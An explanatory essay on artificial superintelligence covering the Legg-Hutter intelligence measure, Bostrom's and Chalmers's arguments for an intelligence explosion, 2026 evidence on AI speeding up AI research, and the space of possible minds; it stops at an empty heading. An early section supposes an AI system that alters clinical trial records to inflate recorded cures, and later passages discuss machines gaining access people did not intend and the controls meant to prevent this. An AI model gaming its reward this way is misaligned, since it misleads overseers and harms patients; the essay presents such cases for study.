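# Minds beyond human intelligence and discoveries beyond human control

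## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists as of October 2026, but several large companies are trying to build one. Two worries recur in the literature. One is that such a machine would pursue goals that people do not share. The other is that, even if it did exactly what people asked, it would discover things whose effects they could not foresee or contain.

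Some gene therapies use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, but some patients have antibodies that block the virus. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a better viral shell. The system finds a true general rule, unknown to any biologist, for predicting which shells will get past the immune system. The company's own scientists would not have found it. Doctors apply the rule and patients recover. Then someone else reads the published rule and applies it to a deadly virus.

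### Two separate dangers

The machine in that story pursued the goal that the company gave it and reported a true result. The harm came from the knowledge, not from a fault in the machine, and it would have happened even if a human biologist had found the rule.

A system with the wrong goal can do harm without discovering anything. Suppose the company puts another system in charge of its clinical trials and rewards it for the number of patients recorded as cured. The system learns to alter the records. People have long falsified records, so this takes no new knowledge, and patients suffer because the system pursued recorded cures instead of their health.

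People can discover dangerous knowledge without a machine. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the example of relativity and quantum mechanics, which underlie much of modern molecular biology, medicine and computing but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and Nielsen thinks dual uses are nearly inevitable when people greatly deepen their understanding of matter. He argues that even a superintelligence that remained purely a tool would speed up understanding, and so add to the power of whoever held it. Nielsen suggests there might be an easy recipe for ending humanity that people have so far been too stupid to find. He gives no evidence that one exists, but argues that nobody has grounds to rule it out.

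Whether a well-behaved machine would keep such a rule secret depends on whom it serves. If it serves its users and they want the rule, it gives them the rule. If it serves humanity at large, it has to work out at the moment of discovery what strangers will later do with the result, and in the gene therapy case the first use is a cure. The two dangers can combine, since a machine with wrong goals could find the rule and use it, but they need different remedies. Correcting a system's goals does not help once the rule has been published, and altered trial records would still be a problem even if the rule were kept secret. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. It is about dangerous knowledge and does not require a disobedient machine.

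### Intelligence and agents

Both dangers grow with the machine's ability, so the discussion needs a definition of intelligence that fits machines as well as people. To find one, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). They identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it is related to the individual's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features in their own definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

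An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Legg and Hutter (2007) formalize this definition in *Universal Intelligence*. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. Mathematically, the agent is a rule that uses the whole history so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The agent can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

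Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The agent's only goal is always to collect reward, but what it must do to get that reward depends on the environment.

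Legg and Hutter then add up an agent's performance over every environment in a very large class:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its "universal intelligence". A single environment is $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ therefore halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. The sign $\Sigma$ adds the weighted rewards.

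Which of two agents is better can depend on how much early reward counts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but by round 1,000 the second is ahead. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward and leave the timing to each environment, which can give out its limited total early or late.

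The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward the use of this principle. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

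Being intelligent in this sense does not guarantee success. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks a player "Yes or No?" at each, handing over the note whenever the player says "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player answers "Yes" without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A dull player who had missed the pattern might have survived. The intelligent player still chose well on the evidence he had, which gave no sign that he would be shot.

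Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores very low on this scale because it collects a great deal of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, scores highest, but no computer can run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall, and they suspect that the human brain may be too specialised in processing the human senses to score especially well.

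### What the measure leaves out

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the agent's inner workings out of their definition of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and John Searle had imagined a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. Legg and Hutter answer that efficiency, understanding and consciousness matter to them only to the extent that they change measurable performance. For questions of danger this is mostly a reasonable choice, because a machine's effects on people do not depend on whether it understands what it is doing. Efficiency is harder to dismiss, because nobody could build Block's table, and cost and speed determine which machines people do build.

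The treatment of goals causes more trouble, because in the formula the environment supplies the reward and the agent's only aim is to collect it. An agent that ignored the reward and skillfully pursued a goal of its own would get a low score, though it might be the most dangerous agent. So $\Upsilon$ measures how well an agent does at tasks set by something else. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system between agent and environment. They did not give the agent control of its own reward, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

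The measure also has mathematical difficulties. No program can compute $K$, so a practical test can at best approximate the measure, which Legg and Veness (2011) describe as "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. $K$ also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter thought that this number would be small for any reasonable machine. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on $K$, so a shift of 20 bits can multiply the weight by about a million.

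Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage this can do. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all of the total weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the foolish policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because it expects any departure to lose it nearly all future reward. Measured with a different reference machine, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective. The machines in such proofs are contrived, and the result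 would matter much less if there were a principled way to exclude them, but nobody has found one.

Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determines almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

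Researchers still have no agreed definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) compares six candidates: scores on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and prediction. Chen prefers a version of the last, which combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. He takes his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this kind could be more or less satisfactory but not right or wrong. By that standard, Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition has proved more satisfactory than their equation, because most arguments about superintelligence require a machine that can reach its goals in many different settings, and few depend on its exact score.

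### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes this definition, under which a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is with the best humans in each field, and the machine can surpass them by thinking faster or by thinking better. Deep Blue, which only played chess, does not meet this definition, nor would a machine that only equalled the best scientists.

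Müller and Bostrom also needed a lower threshold for the survey of AI researchers they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he could not say what a typical human was.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, without harmful side effects. The system that altered the trial records was misaligned because it pursued the wrong goal. A system that cured its patients by using up every other hospital's blood supply would have the right goal but still be misaligned because of the side effects. The definition does not require the intended goals to be good. Nielsen doubts that anyone can sensibly define a safe and aligned system for everybody, since his own idea of safety is unlikely to match Vladimir Putin's.

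An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A permanent global tyranny might be one even if nobody died in its creation. In the survey, Müller and Bostrom asked what the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be, and respondents gave an average probability of 18% to the worst answer, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The averages were 18% and 24% among participants in two conferences on the theory and future of AI, and 6% and 8% in two groups of mostly technical researchers. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and their answers predate modern language models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The survey also didn't distinguish between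 the two dangers, because it asked about overall impact and not about how the harm would arise.

### From Butler to Good

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People were creating their own successors, he wrote, and would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He still called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude had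 already begun. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that the piece offended Darwin and that Butler later worked it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Alan Turing (1951) referred to *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs.

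The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the idea into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument assumes that better designs remain to be found, and that with each improvement, the machines' design ability grows by more than the difficulty of the next improvement. Unlike Butler, Good wanted to go ahead, and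 his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early.

Butler and Turing wrote about who would be in charge, as did Good in his proviso about docility. Good's remark about the last invention also points to the other danger. If people no longer need to invent things, machines will do the inventing, and people will have to live with inventions they did not make and may not understand.

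### AI in late 2026

Present systems are not superintelligent, but they have improved very quickly on the abilities that matter for Good's argument. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system scored about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the set. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 expert questions from many fields, leading models often scored below 10% in early 2025, and *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that newer ones had passed 40% by the middle of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time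 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as far as METR's current tasks can measure. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that its Claude models, still supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is the most relevant of the four to an intelligence explosion, but it is also the weakest evidence, because Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

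## What it means for a mind to exceed human intelligence

Bostrom's definition specifies how far a superintelligence must surpass the best humans, but not in what way. His 2014 book distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

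### Three forms of superintelligence

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do ten years of thinking in about 8.8 hours. A mathematician could give it a problem in the morning and have the results of a decade's work by evening.

In biology the gain would be much smaller, because cells would not grow any faster. A week-long test of a drug on a cell culture would take about 190 years by the mind's own clock, and a six-month clinical trial would take 5,000 years. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the published research, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Simulations help only to a degree, because they run faster than the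 real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check them against it.

Kelly overstates the point about physicists, since a better thinker can notice things in old data that everyone else missed and choose experiments that settle more questions at once. But experiments still cause delays. Suppose researchers on a ten-year drug project spend nine years thinking and one year waiting for cells and patients. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about eight hours but the waiting still takes a year, so the project goes ten times faster.

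A collective superintelligence could consist of minds no better than a good human researcher. If a gene therapy company has 20,000 viral shells to examine and each takes a day, one researcher would need about 55 years, while 20,000 copies of an equally good program would need a day. Copies help much less with a 200-step proof in which each step depends on the one before, although they can try different routes at the same time. Large organisations already do things that no single person could, such as designing an airliner. They don't count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to far outperform any existing one, including companies and the scientific community.

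Quality is harder to define. A mouse thinking at 10,000 times its normal speed would still not learn algebra, and neither would a million mice working together. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines a superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a human mind that only ran faster would not qualify. People cannot easily say what the extra ability would be, just as a mouse has no idea what algebra is. Whether such a mind could grasp truths that people never could is a separate question.

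Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. For example, a speed superintelligence that fits ten years of thought into a working day might use those years to design a better kind of mind.

### Why superhuman minds seem possible

The usual argument that machines could surpass people starts from the human brain, a physical organ that evolution produced without foresight and under tight limits. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Engineers do not face these limits. A data centre can fill a warehouse and draw hundreds of megawatts, and its chips switch billions of times a second. The human brain is therefore unlikely to be the most intelligent system that physics allows.

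These figures show only that the limits on brains are not limits on thinking in general. They do not measure intelligence, because a transistor does far less each time it switches than a neuron does when it fires, and a computer running the wrong program achieves nothing even if it draws a megawatt.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the more basic claim that people can build a machine of human-level intelligence. One relies on emulation, or simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people will be able to emulate it, they will be able to build human-level AI. The physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate the brain, because he thought the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses those processes too. Another objection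 is that a perfect imitation might still lack a mind. Chalmers answers, much as Legg and Hutter did, that behaviour is what matters for this argument. A non-physical soul that steered the brain would be a more serious obstacle. Chalmers sees little evidence for one but does not consider the question entirely settled.

His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence blindly, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The weak point of this argument is that intelligence may have needed a long series of improbable accidents. The existence of people does not show otherwise, because anyone asking how likely intelligence was must live on a planet where those accidents happened.

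### The argument from self-improvement

Good argued in a single step that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers reconstructed the argument with three premises. He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence.

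1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

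The arguments from emulation and evolution support the first premise. The main reason for caution is the record of forecasts. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the obstacle was software, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

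The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Kelly suggests that humans may already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence when he asks what evidence people have that "the limit is not us". Energy and skull size limit human brains, which is evidence against his suggestion, and so is chess, where machines have gone far beyond the best human players.

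### Whether intelligence has a single scale

All three premises rank minds by intelligence, and Kelly denies that anyone can do this. He invites readers to try ranking animals such as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects engineers to create many new kinds of thinking, each better than human thinking at some things and worse at others.

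Bostrom's definition does not need a single scale, however. A student who beats another in every subject is ahead even if nobody knows how to weigh music against physics. Kelly would answer that no mind can win in every subject, because every design involves trade-offs. He points out that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. A large hospital can be better than a village doctor at both surgery and diagnosis, because it has more money, staff and equipment. Likewise, a machine with vastly more computing power than a brain might be better than any human at every task, even if a specialised machine would beat it at each one. Kelly is right that such a machine could be too expensive to build, and this argument covers only whether it is possible.

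Chalmers answers the objection differently, by restating the argument for an explosion without the word "intelligence". His version has three conditions. First, some ability G must amplify itself, so that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at making systems with G. Second, people must be able to create a system with more G than they have. Third, some other ability H that people care about must rise with G. Programming might serve as G, because a better programmer could write a program that is a better programmer still. If scientific reasoning improves along with programming, it will explode too. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy. An intelligence explosion might therefore greatly increase some abilities and leave others, such as wisdom, nearly unchanged.

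Kelly also wrote in 2017 that he could find no exponential growth in any measure of AI performance, only in the resources going into it. METR's time horizons have since risen exponentially, but they measure how long tasks take people, and a task that takes twice as long does not necessarily require twice the intelligence.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that superhuman ability would have the consequences that Good expected. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both changed society enormously. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they object to the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence and separate intelligence into capability and power.

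Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but people have gone from stone axes to nuclear reactors, so most of the increase in their power must have come from tools and organisation. A very capable machine might likewise have little power if people gave it no access to money, laboratories or weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend controls such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their thesis that a long causal chain lies between a gain in capability and its effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise only when people deploy the system.

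The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a capable machine can use and design tools, and it may find ways to get access that people did not mean to give it. Whether its capability becomes power therefore depends partly on how well people maintain controls on it. Even a machine with no access to anything outside its own computer could report a dangerous result to someone with a laboratory.

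Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people already perform close to the best possible level in many tasks. Noughts and crosses is a trivial example, since even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player. No mind can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. If many important tasks are like this, no machine could greatly exceed humans in "virtually all domains of interest". On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

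*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, treats these as predictions that events will prove wrong. Even if both predictions held, they would not show that people are close to the best possible performance in mathematics or drug design.

### Diminishing returns

Chalmers's argument depends most on its third premise, the step from AI+ to superintelligence. He calls the first superhuman machine AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ then creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, and so on. If every machine in the series can create the next, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

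The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. If instead the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on, the series can continue forever without reaching 22% above its starting point. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so this alone does not produce an intelligence explosion.

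The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the intelligence explosion partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Economic history supports him. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research. Chalmers concedes that the proportionality thesis may fail for some systems or beyond some level, but replies that it only has to hold for one kind of machine and for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. This makes the claim much more modest, but it also means that only evidence about actual machines can show whether the condition holds.

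The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of it, such as a logarithmic one. He requires a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for a large number to mean a large difference, but people have very little practice judging minds above their own level.

Faster machines could also speed up the process without being more intelligent. Suppose that AI systems design the next generation of chips, and that each doubling of speed takes them two years by their own clock. The first doubling takes two years of calendar time, the second one year and the third six months. If this continued, speed would become infinite after four years. Physics rules that out, and chip factories would cause delays much earlier. Chalmers suggests that speed and intelligence might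 still reach the limits of what is physically possible.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so researchers can begin to measure how much AI progress speeds up further progress. People often call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any such feedback and others only when AI improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues ask more precisely whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress gets faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because the automated researchers might also run out of easy ideas.

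There are clear signs that AI helps with AI research. Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). When Anthropic compared decisions in AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and all these figures come from companies describing their own products.

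Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ is the capability of the resulting AI systems. An elasticity $\varepsilon$ gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With other inputs fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

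$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term describes how past progress affects the search for new improvements, and it is small if good ideas are getting harder to find. The second describes the loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4 and the second 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and growth would gradually slow. If the second term rose to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

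To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

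Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's best models gained 16 points over the same period, from early 2025. The productivity gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is self-reported. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

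The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for reaching a firm conclusion.

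Other inputs could also slow the loop. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, and better ideas might not help much without more computing power to test them. AI systems may also improve only some parts of the process. If a training method has two necessary stages that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost, and any further savings must come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that ends when the neglected part becomes the bottleneck. METR does not consider the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple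 by 2029. The median among superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) was 8%.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, games and much of programming, and skill in those areas may be enough to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce a machine that designs excellent learning algorithms but is no better than people at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Such a machine would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but one of its algorithms might let its successors learn those other skills from very little data.

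## Minds built differently from ours

A sped-up copy of a human brain would surpass people and still think much as they do, while a machine no more able than a person could work on quite different principles. Both belong to the space of possible minds, which is the set of all the ways to build a mind. Human minds are one small region of it. The idea comes from *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman.

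Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) explains that Sloman proposed to survey what different systems can do and then work out what enables them to do it. The survey would run from thermostats, which hardly anyone would call minds, through bacteria to animals, people and computers. Sloman denied that these systems form a smooth scale. An engineer can make a thermostat more sensitive, for example, but it will never remember yesterday's temperature unless someone adds a memory. *The Universe of Minds*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), lists the differences Sloman proposed, including whether a system can put off a goal, whether people can reprogram it, and whether it can model other minds.

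In later work Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", or sets of requirements a design has to meet. Like Kelly, he expected trade-offs between designs and no single best one. A machine can therefore be close to people in one respect and far from them in another, so there may be no single answer to how different it is from us.

### Three maps of the space

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a dot within it because they share a brain architecture. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than humans but would still be people in some sense. A larger region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds every other possible mind. Two AI designs, Yudkowsky writes,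 might be less alike than a person and a petunia. The sphere sits within a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because it produces complex designs without thinking.

Yudkowsky also warns against generalizing about all possible minds, because there are about two to the power of a trillion designs that take a trillion bits or less to specify. A claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason not to predict what every AI will do by imagining oneself in its place. Some claims about all minds can still be proved. For instance, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so no mind that is a program can. His map has no axes, so the distance between two points on it measures nothing.

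In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Murray Shanahan (2024) imagines a graph that plots how human-like a thing is against its capacity for consciousness, by which he means how far words such as "awareness", "feeling" and "emotion" apply to it. People use these words as part of living together in a shared world. Shanahan argues that to find out whether the words apply to something strange, people must be able to arrange an encounter with it, at least in principle, and look for purpose in its behaviour.

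His example is a blank white cube found on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are computations. One simulates a world, and another controls a body in that world. Engineers then add a second body to the simulated world for a person to control. The person can use it to meet whatever lives in the cube, and may start to call it conscious after getting to know it over a long time.

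If people could not make sense of a thing's behaviour however hard they studied it, they would have no use for the vocabulary of consciousness in describing it. Shanahan therefore expects the graph to be empty where human-likeness is very low and capacity for consciousness is above zero, a region he calls the "void of inscrutability". One objection is that such a being might have experiences that nobody could ever detect. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Shanahan replies that there is no hidden fact of this kind, because words for experience get their meaning from what people can observe in common. Readers who believe in private experience will not accept that this region must be empty. Even if it is, a machine could still be dangerous, since a thing to which no one can apply the word "conscious" might act on the world very effectively. The graph also measures other minds against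 humans, which Ball, in *The Space of Possible Minds*, thinks researchers should stop doing.

Yampolskiy argues that if minds are physical processes that a computer can simulate accurately, then every mind corresponds to a program. A program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so every possible mind has its own number. One of his proofs that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind that has a favourite number, copies it with the next number as its favourite, and repeats the step forever. Another adds a delay of one nanosecond to each step of a mind's thinking, then two, then three, and so on. Both proofs work if such tiny changes make a new mind, but they do not show that minds vary in any interesting way, because all the minds in each series think alike.

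The list also doesn't show which numbers are minds. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program will behave in a certain way, unless all programs do or none do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check, though this would miss minds that are slow to show themselves. He also argues that people can never fully understand some minds, because a human brain has a finite number of states and some minds have many more. That is true if full understanding requires a separate brain state for every state of the other mind. People can usually understand something with fewer states than that, as a chess player understands the rules without picturing every possible position.

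### Why the size of the space predicts little

The number of possible minds may be a poor guide to what future machines will be like. *Artificial Fun* (2016) concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, because human minds can perform only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms. But an algorithm that no human can perform might also be a very bad one.

The word "most" raises a deeper difficulty because an infinite list has no fixed proportions. In the usual order, half of all whole numbers are even. If someone lists them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the entries are even. Likewise, the share of intelligent minds on Yampolskiy's list depends on how the list is ordered.

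Builders do not pick at random from the space of possible minds, even if that space is finite. Nearly every possible page of letters is gibberish, yet a library contains almost no gibberish because writers and publishers choose what goes into books. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) points out that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect people to build it. The space of possible minds shows only that human-like results need an explanation. Predicting which minds will exist requires knowing what companies can afford and sell, how they train their systems, and what that training produces.

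### Four hard cases

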